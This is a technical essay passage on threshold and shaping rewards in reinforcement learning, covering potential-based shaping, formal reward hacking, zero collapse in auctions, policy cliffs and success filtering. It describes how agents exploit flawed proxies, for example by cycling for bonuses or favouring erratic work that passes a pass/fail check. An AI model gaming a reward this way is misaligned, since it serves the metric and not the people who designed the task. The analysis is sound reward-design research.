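A threshold bonus creates the same problem. In the water tank from the first section, the level rises by one unit per hour when the pump is on and falls by one unit per hour when it is off. Suppose the earlier rewards are replaced by a reward of 10 for filling the tank to level 10, which ends the task. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time the level rises from 7 to 8. The discount factor is 0.99.

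Starting from level 7, filling the tank takes three hours and gives a return of $1 + 0.99^2 \times 10$, or 10.80. The controller could instead switch the pump on and off in alternate hours, so that the level goes 8, 7, 8, 7 and it collects the bonus every second hour:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.9801} \approx 50.25$$

The best policy therefore never fills the tank, because thirteen crossings are already worth more than filling it. A smaller bonus would help, but the designer would have to know how small to make it, which depends on the prize, the discount factor and how quickly the agent can get back below the threshold.

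### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the shaping reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer picks a function $\phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

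Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential.

For the tank, let $\phi$ be 1 at levels 8 and 9 and 0 everywhere else. Rising from 7 to 8 earns $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$. Falling back to 7 an hour later earns $0.99 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which is discounted to $-0.99$. The cycle is worth exactly 0, so the bonus gives the controller no incentive to repeat it.

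The same cancellation works on any path. Over three steps, through states $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\phi(s_3) - \phi(s_2)]$$

The term $\gamma\phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does $\gamma^2\phi(s_2)$. Only $\gamma^3\phi(s_3) - \phi(s_0)$ remains. Over $N$ steps the total is

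$$\gamma^N\phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0)$$

The middle terms of this telescoping sum cancel, leaving $\gamma^N\phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0)$. The agent can't affect $\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^N\phi(s_N)$ shrinks towards zero. The shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, $-\phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

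The discount in the formula is easy to leave out. If the designer uses $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, the controller gains 1 for rising and loses 1 for falling an hour later, which is worth only 0.99 after discounting. The net gain is 0.01 per cycle, or about 0.50 in total discounted reward if it cycles forever. That is too little to outweigh a prize of 10, but it might outweigh a very small or distant one.

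Even when the formula is right, the shaping rewards around a cycle don't always sum to exactly zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that a loop of $L$ steps that starts and ends in state $s$ is worth $(\gamma^L - 1)\phi(s)$. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Rising from 7 to 8 and falling back is then worth about +0.02. This gives the controller no reason to cycle, because repeating the loop forever adds up to 1, and the controller gets a total of 1 from the shaping whatever it does.

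### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer knows neither how actions change the state nor what the task's own reward is. For any shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which it makes a wrong policy the best one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains that the proof constructs such a task by choosing its transition probabilities.

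Other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks. If the prize for filling the tank were 60 instead of 10, filling it would return 59.8 with the simple crossing bonus, while cycling would still return 50.25, so the best policy would be the same as without the bonus. Cycling would be best only if the prize were below 50.25. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who knows the task well therefore has more freedom than the theorem allows, but has to check each bonus against the agent's alternatives.

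### Zero potential at the end

Most training uses episodes that end when the agent reaches an end state or time runs out. The term $\gamma^N\phi(s_N)$ then no longer vanishes, and the agent can increase it by choosing where to stop.

Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, moving to the first earns $100 + 10\gamma$, while moving to the second earns $1000\gamma$. The second move therefore earns more whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes this problem. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there.

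For a threshold potential, this means that later deductions cancel the bonus. On the way from level 7 to level 10, the tank's controller receives 0.99 for crossing the line, −0.01 for the hour it stays above it, and −1 for finishing, which add up to 0 after discounting. The last deduction is necessary, though it may look like a penalty for success. If the designer stopped each episode after 100 hours and left out this deduction, a controller above the line at that moment would keep a discounted bonus of $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, for being there.

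A potential-based threshold bonus can therefore never give the agent a lasting reason to be above the threshold. If the designer values ending above it, that has to be part of the task's own reward.

The error from ignoring this rule at a time limit can be small. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in the lava that kills their agents, but left it unchanged when time ran out after 324 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover term was at most 4% of the largest potential. The term would be much larger in short episodes.

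### Paying by the hour and paying once

Designers also often give a threshold bonus for every step the agent spends above the threshold, or only the first time the agent reaches it.

With a bonus of 1 for every hour that ends at level 8 or 9, the controller's best policy is to hover between those levels forever, which is worth 100. Even a bonus slightly above 0.1 an hour would keep it from ever finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed endings. An hourly bonus makes sense if the designer wants the water to stay high, as in the first section, but it is a poor way to get the controller to fill the tank quickly.

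If the controller can collect the bonus only once, crossing the threshold again earns no further bonus. But the reward then depends on whether the controller has already collected it. If the state contains only the water level, rising from 7 to 8 earns 1 the first time and 0 after that, although the state and action are identical. The reward is then no longer a function of the state and action, as a Markov decision process requires it to be. The designer can fix this by adding a yes/no entry to the state that records whether the controller has collected the bonus.

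| Bonus, starting at level 7 | Return from filling the tank at once | Best return without ever filling it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 0 |
| 1 for every upward crossing | 10.80 | 50.25 |
| 1 for every hour above the line | 11.79 | 100 |
| 1 for the first crossing only | 10.80 | 1 |
| Potential-based | 9.80 | 0 |

A once-only bonus can change the best policy, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also notes. It looks safe in the table because the tank can't be filled without crossing the threshold. Suppose instead that a delivery robot earns 10 at the customer's door and a once-only bonus of 1 when its battery first passes 80%. It already has enough charge to reach the door in two steps, which gives a return of 9.90. If it detours to the charger, it gets the bonus on the third step and reaches the door on the sixth, for a return of 0.98 + 9.51 = 10.49. The robot therefore takes the detour,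 although the designer only wants the parcel delivered. With a bonus below about 0.4, it would go straight to the door.

The potential-based form can use the same memory. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent on a grid must pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records how many flags the agent has picked up, $n$, and the potential is

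$$\phi = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$, so the potential is a staircase with one step per flag. The agent gets a reward for each flag as it picks it up, and because the sum telescopes, the rewards don't change which policy is best.

### When a step replaces the true objective

So far, the threshold bonus has been added to a reward that already measures what the designer wants. Many threshold rewards replace that reward instead. For instance, a designer who wants high quality may give a reward of 1 when quality is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for such replacements.

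Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The pair can therefore still be unhackable when the proxy gives equal returns to some policies whose true returns differ. Whether a pair is hackable also depends on the environment and on which policies one considers.

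The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two, so it is unhackable, at least for a robot that simply decides which rooms to clean.

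A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable proxy. It turns at least one difference in true reward into a tie, but never reverses a difference or breaks a tie. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy reward of 1 per room is a simplification, since any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together more reward than the kitchen alone, even though they are really worth only 2.5.

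A step function seems a perfect candidate for a simplification, because higher quality never earns less. That is correct as long as every policy produces one certain quality. The trouble starts when outcomes vary. Compare a policy that always produces a quality of 0.79 with one that produces 0.8 half the time and 0 otherwise:

| Policy | True value (average quality) | Proxy value (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
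| Always 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.8 half the time, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The erratic policy scores higher under the proxy, although its work is about half as good on average. The step preserves the order of single outcomes but not the order of their averages, and expected return is an average. This is the gambling incentive described in the previous section. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example in which the true reward is a smooth bell curve over a row of states and the proxy is a step. In their example, moving at random to one of two other states has a higher expected true reward than staying put, but a lower expected proxy reward.

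### Why hackable proxies are so common

Their main theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all slight variations in its action probabilities. A reward is trivial if all policies in the set have the same return under it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on the set, they must rank all its policies in exactly the same order. A non-trivial proxy is therefore hackable if it gives equal returns to even two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

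The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the true and proxy rewards are both non-trivial and form an unhackable pair. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Any policy $\pi$ has the same true return as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ for some $\alpha$, and the same proxy return as the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$ for some $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies the same way.

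The same method gives a counterexample for any step. If the best policy always achieves a quality of 1 and the worst always achieves 0, then a policy that always achieves 0.79 has $\alpha = 0.79$ and $\beta = 0$. Choosing between the best and worst policies at random, with the probability of the best set halfway between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, gives perfect work 39.5% of the time and worthless work otherwise. This mixture has a lower true value than the 0.79 policy but a higher proxy value. Policies without memory can't make one random choice and follow it throughout, so for them the proof instead uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

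Potential-based shaping leaves the order of all policies unchanged. A step reward does too when the true quantity has only two possible values, one on each side of the threshold, because the step then only changes the scale of that quantity.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if one considers only policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite, there is always some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does, but a given threshold reward may not be such a proxy. The table above, for example, compares only two policies, and each could be a fixed choice of working method, one reliable and one erratic.

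A designer can't always find a reward that sorts policies into "pass" and "fail". In a small environment with four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a reward could make two of the policies equal in value, but any reward that made three equal made all four equal.

The definition is demanding because one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. The paper acknowledges that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggests that later work could ignore disagreements below some size or weight them by how likely training is to run into them.

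For a single threshold, we can at least calculate how large the damage could be. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and a policy passes the 0.8 threshold with probability $p$, its average quality is between $0.8p$ and $0.8 + 0.2p$.

| Pass rate | Lowest possible average quality | Highest possible average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

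An agent that can pass every time will therefore do reasonably good work, though the step gives it no reason to do better than 0.8. When pass rates are low, the proxy value is a very poor guide to the true value: the pass rate can rise from 10% to 50% while average quality falls by half.

### Learning speed

The theorem about potentials concerns which policy is best, but a learner may take a very long time to find that policy. Wiewiora compared two learners that keep tables of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. One learner receives the shaping rewards, and the other receives no shaping but starts with its estimates higher by $\phi(s)$. Wiewiora showed that, after the same experiences, both make identical changes to their estimates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on differences between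 the estimates in a state, as they do in most common methods.

A threshold potential thus amounts to an initial guess that states above the line are worth 1 more than states below it. This guess doesn't help an agent reach the line for the first time, because the potential is 0 everywhere below the line and moves there earn no shaping reward, even if they bring the agent closer. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, and in most tasks this value rises gradually toward the goal.

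Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how the choice of potential affects learning. Their agents saw only a small area around themselves and had to find the single gap in a line of lava. They compared two potentials that both satisfy the theorem. One based on the shortest walkable path led to faster learning than no shaping, while one based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference. In a similar task with a wall and a narrower view, some agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, even though looping was not the best policy. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small positive reward for standing still, but the failures continued when they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty.

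The straight-line potential also led to more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training. The potential was negative during an episode and zero at its end, so falling into the lava brought an immediate shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward was about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, but the agent has to learn this.

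A threshold potential can have the same flaw. If the potential is −1 below the threshold and 0 above it, an agent that dies below the threshold immediately earns a reward of 1, the same as for crossing it. If the potential is instead 0 below and 1 above, dying below the threshold earns nothing and dying above it incurs a penalty of 1. The best policy is the same with either potential, but the second seems safer for training.

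### Approximation and moving thresholds

Large tasks need a neural network instead of a table of values, which makes the exact results approximate. PPO, for example, trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns. Shaping changes the value the critic has to learn from $V(s)$ to $V(s) - \phi(s)$. When $\phi$ is a step, the critic has to learn a sudden drop at the threshold, and if the agent can't observe the measured quantity directly, its observations may not show which side of the threshold it is on. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation and the reuse of stored experience among the features of modern training that make it necessary to re-examine the guarantee.

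Designers may also want to raise a threshold as the agent improves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. This requires each step to subtract the same potential that was credited on the previous step. Suppose the tank is at level 8 when the designer raises the threshold from 8 to 9. The controller has already received credit for a potential of 1, so the next step must subtract 1. If the program recalculates the potential of level 8 under the new threshold, it subtracts 0, and the controller keeps a bonus that should have been cancelled.

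### A base reward that is itself a step

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task's own reward, whether or not that reward is well designed. If the task gives a reward of 10 for reaching a quality of 0.8, the designer can add a potential that rises smoothly with quality. The agent then gets some credit for moving from 0.3 to 0.4, which may help it find the threshold. But the shaping subtracts this credit at the end of the episode, so the agent's best choice is still to stop at 0.8 on an easy task and do nothing on a hard one.

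If the two policies in the 0.79 example start from the same state, shaping changes their proxy values by the same amount, so the erratic policy stays 0.5 ahead of the reliable one. To reverse that ranking, the designer has to change the task's own reward, for example by also rewarding quality below 0.8.

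## How learning algorithms behave near a step

Training can fail even when the best policy under a threshold reward is exactly what the designer wants, because training may never reach that policy. A learner starts from some initial behaviour and improves using the rewards it happens to receive, and near a step many of those rewards are identical.

### How random actions smooth a step

Take the agent that earns 10 for a quality of at least 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and ignore the cost of effort. Changing the quality from 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't change the reward, so the reward alone gives no direction for improvement. Policy gradient methods get round this by making the agent's actions random. Suppose the policy is an aim $a$, and each attempt misses the aim by a normal error with standard deviation $s$. The expected reward is then $10\,\Phi((a-0.8)/s)$, which rises smoothly with the aim. Its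 slope is

$$\frac{10}{s}\; n\!\left(\frac{a-0.8}{s}\right)$$

where $n$ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a step from 0 to 1 to make the same point: the average over random actions has a slope everywhere, although the step itself is flat on both sides.

The learner doesn't have access to this formula, so it has to estimate the slope from its attempts. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, multiplies the reward of each attempt $x$ by $(x-a)/s^2$ and averages the results. With an aim of $a = 0.7$ and a spread of $s = 0.1$, an attempt that reaches 0.85 contributes $10 \times 0.15/0.01 = 150$, which pushes the aim up. An attempt that reaches 0.65 contributes 0, because its reward is 0. Over very many attempts, the average approaches the true slope, 24.2.

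Estimating the slope takes many attempts when few of them succeed. The last column below gives the number of attempts at which the estimate's typical error is as large as the slope, so a learner needs several times that many for a reliable update.

| Aim (spread 0.1) | Chance of reaching 0.8 | Slope of expected reward | Attempts until error equals slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 39.9 | 2 |
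| 0.7 | 16% | 24.2 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.44 | 745 |
| 0.3 | 0.00003% | 0.00015 | 3.5 million |

At an aim of 0.3 the slope still isn't zero, but in practically every batch all the attempts fail, so the batch produces no update. Suh and colleagues say that randomness helps in flat regions because some samples escape them, but at this aim almost none do.

More randomness helps a learner that is aiming below the threshold. With a spread of 0.2 instead of 0.1, a learner aiming at 0.5 needs about 15 attempts to pass instead of 745. But the wider spread makes a good policy worse, because an aim of 1.0 passes 84% of the time instead of 98%. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) analyses the general form of this trade-off, in which more smoothing from the noise moves the objective further from the original problem. A designer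 can start with a wide spread and narrow it later, provided the policy is safely past the threshold by then.

Language models have a similar problem. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected update for a prompt is close to zero when the rewards for the model's answers have a small standard deviation. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half the answers pass and about 0.03 when only one in a thousand passes or only one in a thousand fails. Prompts the model almost always passes therefore contribute as little as those it almost always fails. The result also holds for PPO. Optimisers that rescale each update don't solve the problem, because they rescale the whole batch and these prompts still contribute very little relative to the others.

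### Differentiating through a step

Some simulators can calculate how the reward of each attempt would change if the action changed slightly. Averaging these derivatives usually gives a less noisy estimate of the slope of the expected reward than REINFORCE does, but it fails at a step. Every attempt lands on a flat part, so every derivative is 0 and the average is 0, whatever the true slope is. The variance of the estimates is also 0, so a program that uses variance to measure reliability would rate them as perfectly reliable.

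Replacing the step with a steep ramp doesn't help much. Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 10 between qualities of 0.799 and 0.801. With an aim of 0.7 and a spread of 0.1, about one attempt in 200 lands on the ramp, where the derivative is 5,000. The average derivative is now correct in theory, but about 62% of batches of 100 attempts miss the ramp entirely and give an estimate of 0. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A ramp has to be wide compared with the spread of the attempts before its slope helps much.

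How much this matters in practice is less clear. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed the problem in the earlier paper's test cases. But on standard robot control tasks, they got strong results by weighting the two kinds of estimate according to their variance at each time step, without checking for jumps. Empirical bias seemed to matter little in those tasks, and ordinary noise in the estimates was the larger obstacle. The jumps there come from physical contact rather than a designer's threshold, so the finding may not hold for a reward with a large flat region.

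### Zero collapse in an auction

In the cases so far, the learner started in the flat region. *Zero Collapse* shows that a learner can also start outside that region, improve, and then fall into it.

In the paper's experiments, a program takes part in five auctions per episode against a rival that always bids 5. Bids above 5 win, bids below 5 lose, and a tie goes to either bidder at random. The program pays its bid after each win and, at the end of the episode, receives the value of everything it has won. In the example the paper examines most closely, each win is worth 10. Bidding just over 5 every time earns about 5 per auction, or about 25 in total, the maximum. Bidding 10 wins but makes no profit.

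The researchers started the bids around 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the program would win from the start. From there, lower bids earn more, so training moves the bids towards 5. Near 5, an update that is slightly too large can push most of them into the flat region.

A policy can fall below the step much more easily than it can climb back. When it loses every auction in a batch, every return is 0, so the basic REINFORCE update is exactly 0. Suppose the average bid has fallen to 4.5 and the spread has shrunk to 0.1, the smallest the experiments allowed. Each bid then has about a one in 3.5 million chance of exceeding 5 and winning. A training run of 500 updates, with 250 bids per update, would have only about a 4% chance of producing even one winning bid.

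The researchers trained each version with three random seeds and several learning rates, which set the size of the updates. REINFORCE never kept a high reward in the basic set-up. At the lowest learning rate, the reward in all three runs rose briefly and then collapsed to near zero. At the middle rate, two runs collapsed and the third stayed at a low reward. At the highest, none reached a useful reward. The outcomes were the same when the researchers subtracted a baseline, a learned prediction of the return, so that a losing bid could count as worse than expected.

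They also tested an actor-critic method, which updates the policy using a critic's prediction of future reward instead of waiting for the actual return, and its collapse was more striking. At a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, all three runs improved substantially before dropping to near-zero reward, where they stayed for the rest of training. At $10^{-7}$, the runs collapsed much sooner. At $10^{-9}$, they learned slowly and didn't collapse within 500 updates, though they might have later.

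### A critic with the ranking reversed

To find out what went wrong, the researchers repeated one of these actor-critic runs and stopped it near the point of collapse. For a situation with two auctions left, they compared the critic's values for different bids with values they calculated from the auction rules and simulations of the same policy.

| Current bid | Calculated value | Value implied by the critic |
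|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Just above 5 | about 15 | about −5 |

Winning was worth 5 more than losing, but the critic's values implied it was worth 5 less. This seems to be because the program pays for a win at once but receives the win's value only at the end, so the critic has to predict that later income. The program had already won one earlier auction, so even after losing the current one it would receive about 10 at the end, but the critic predicted less than 0.001. If the critic also predicts almost nothing after a win, the estimate for winning includes little besides the payment of about 5, and the updates favour losing bids.

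Smaller updates can't correct an error like this, because they still move the policy in the wrong direction. This diagnosis covers one run in one situation, so other collapses may have had other causes.

### Which remedies worked

The first remedy was to centre the initial bids at 10. When the researchers used a standard random initialisation instead, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs earned zero from start to finish. Centring the bids gave the program rewards to learn from, but it didn't prevent the collapses.

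The second remedy limits the length of each update. The learning rate becomes

$$\alpha_k = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert g_k\rVert^2 + 10^{-12}}}$$

where $g_k$ is the estimated gradient. Since the update is $\alpha_k g_k$, its length is never more than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, however large the gradient is. The third remedy changes the last layer of the policy network. The original layer used a function called ReLU, which outputs 0 for every negative input and therefore stops responding to small changes there. The replacement, softplus, is a smooth version that always responds a little.

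In the table, a run counts as successful if its average reward over the last 100 updates was at least 5, out of a maximum of 25.

| Training method, bids centred at 10 | REINFORCE, successful | Actor-critic, successful | Actor-critic, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | 0 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Limited update length | 18 of 18 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Smooth output | 15 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
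| Both | 17 of 18 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different update sizes and ran the second and fourth methods for 1,000 updates instead of 500. Within the combined treatment, none of the three actor-critic runs collapsed with the smallest updates, two collapsed with medium ones, and all three collapsed with the largest. Smooth outputs alone also stopped working at higher learning rates. In a separate comparison over 1,000 updates, all three actor-critic runs succeeded at $10^{-7}$ and all three collapsed at $10^{-6}$. Once the outputs were smooth, the baseline also made REINFORCE's reward much steadier at one of the higher learning rates.

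In this case the optimal policy was sound, but the algorithm failed to learn it, so rewriting the reward to match the designer's aims more closely would have changed nothing. However, the evidence comes from only one simulated auction with a fixed rival, very small networks and three seeds per setting.

An earlier study, *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022), suggests that such sudden falls are common. It mapped how the expected return changes with the policy's parameters in 27 popular test environments. In many of them, moving the parameters along the policy gradient kept the return steady or raised it for a short distance, then made it drop sharply. A2C, an actor-critic method, often went over these cliffs, while PPO, which discourages large changes to the policy, avoided them. Cliffs can also occur without thresholds in the reward, as when a walking robot falls over after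 a slight change of gait. PPO is still an obvious candidate for the auction, but *Zero Collapse* leaves testing it to future work.

### Ties and the policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* concerns instability in the best policy itself. As the second section described, it proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. It also proves that if the best action is unique in every situation, and stays unique under all slightly different rewards, then small changes in the reward produce only small changes in the best policy.

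Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. Suppose ten solutions to a problem each earn a reward of 1, and the policy picks each of them 10% of the time. If the designer adds 0.001 to the reward for one of them, the best policy picks that one every time. With $m$ tied actions, a share $(m-1)/m$ of the probability moves to the favoured action, which is 90% here. The return rises by less than 0.001, so a designer who watches only the reward could miss the change in behaviour.

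The theorems assume that the reward is continuous, meaning that small changes in an action produce only small changes in its reward. Pass/fail rewards meet this assumption for a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. Such a model can write only finitely many texts, so no text has others arbitrarily close to it, and every reward on such a set is continuous in the mathematical sense. *The Policy Cliff* therefore argues that pass/fail rewards cause trouble because they give the same reward to a vast number of different answers, which creates ties almost everywhere, and not because they are discontinuous. For example, a correct proof, a lucky guess with an invented justification and a correct answer in the wrong format may all earn 1.

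Ties explain why a policy may neglect whatever the reward leaves out, since doing so doesn't reduce its reward. They also explain why a small extra term, such as a bonus for the right format, can have a large effect, because it only has to break a tie. This makes ties useful to a designer who knows which of the tied behaviours is better, but risky when the small difference that breaks the tie comes from an error in the reward.

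A real learner probably won't jump as quickly as the best policy does. A difference of 0.001 between two answers produces a very weak training signal, which noise in the updates can easily hide. When answers tie exactly, the reward doesn't favor any of them, so noise can push the policy from one to another. *The Policy Cliff* suggests that this accounts for some of the variation between training runs.

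### What entropy regularisation costs

One remedy is entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness by adding a bonus equal to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. Tied actions are therefore equally likely, and nearly tied ones are almost equally likely.

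*The Policy Cliff* proves that this removes the jumps. If two rewards differ by at most $\delta$ anywhere, the share of probability that moves in any situation is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The agent from the second section shows the effect. It received a reward of 10 for a quality of 0.8, minus $0.64k$ for effort, and it switched from doing the work to doing nothing when the difficulty $k$ rose from 15.6 to 15.7. If those are its only two options and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent now does the work 54% of the time at 15.6 and 38% at 15.7, instead of 100% and 0%.

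The drawback is that the agent sometimes picks the worse option by design. At a difficulty of 15.5, doing the work is better by 0.08, but the agent still does nothing 31% of the time. Lowering the temperature reduces these mistakes and brings back the sharp switch. The paper also warns that a language model trained this way may give less decisive answers, and may sometimes choose flawed ones that score almost as highly as good ones.

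The guarantee is also weaker for long tasks than it looks. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 5% when only the immediate reward counts. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 500%, which places no limit on the change, since at most 100% of the probability can move. The actual change may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that.

The paper's evidence from trained models is limited, as the author acknowledges. Most of it comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments, in which the changes to the reward were often large. For a more direct test, the author trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly changing the safety reward model or removing about 200 ambiguous prompts shifted the scores on many safety and values benchmarks. But the test had only one model for each condition,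 so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the difference. It also didn't compare pass/fail rewards with graded ones, so the claim that pass/fail rewards make policies less stable is based on the argument about ties, not on a measurement.

### Return thresholds and luck

Sometimes the training method adds a threshold to a reward that had none. In return thresholding, the designer labels an attempt a success if its return exceeds a cut-off, then trains the policy to imitate the successful attempts. Filtering a language model's answers and training on the best ones is a common version.

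Russo (2026) analyses such imitation in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. If success is what the designer really wants, exact imitation of the successes never lowers the success rate, but it may raise the rate very slowly. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The better action appears in 50.5% of the successes, so the imitating policy chooses it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

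The size of the improvement depends on what Russo calls action-influence, which is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, then squared. In the example it is $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$, which is also the relative improvement. Russo shows that if the designer collects fresh attempts after every small update, this method moves the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The points below about cut-offs therefore also apply to threshold rewards.

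A higher cut-off can speed up learning because it can separate good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. If it is too high, it can favour actions that sometimes get very high returns by luck over actions with a better average. Russo's example has 100 actions with returns between 0 and 1. One has dependable returns that average 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns are usually close to 0 or 1. The policy starts by choosing all 100 equally often. The figures below simplify the example by giving the 99 actions the same typical distribution.

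| Cut-off for success | Good action succeeds | Each other action succeeds | Good action's share after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The good action's share starts at 1%. A cut-off of 0.8 triples it, while a cut-off of 0.99 reduces it to about a quarter of its starting value, because an action that usually scores close to 0.9 hardly ever exceeds 0.99. With the higher cut-off, imitation therefore makes the policy worse than it was at the start. This is the same gambling incentive, but it arises here even if the learner does not seek risk, because the filter keeps lucky attempts and discards unlucky ones from the same actions.

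Russo gives an exact formula for the trade-off. Compared with imitation based on the true objective, the expected gain from choosing one action by imitation is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{action-influence under the cut-off}}{\text{action-influence under the true objective}}} \times \text{correlation}$$

where the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the cut-off and under the true objective. Raising the cut-off can increase the first factor while lowering the second. Once the correlation is negative, a larger first factor only makes the damage worse.

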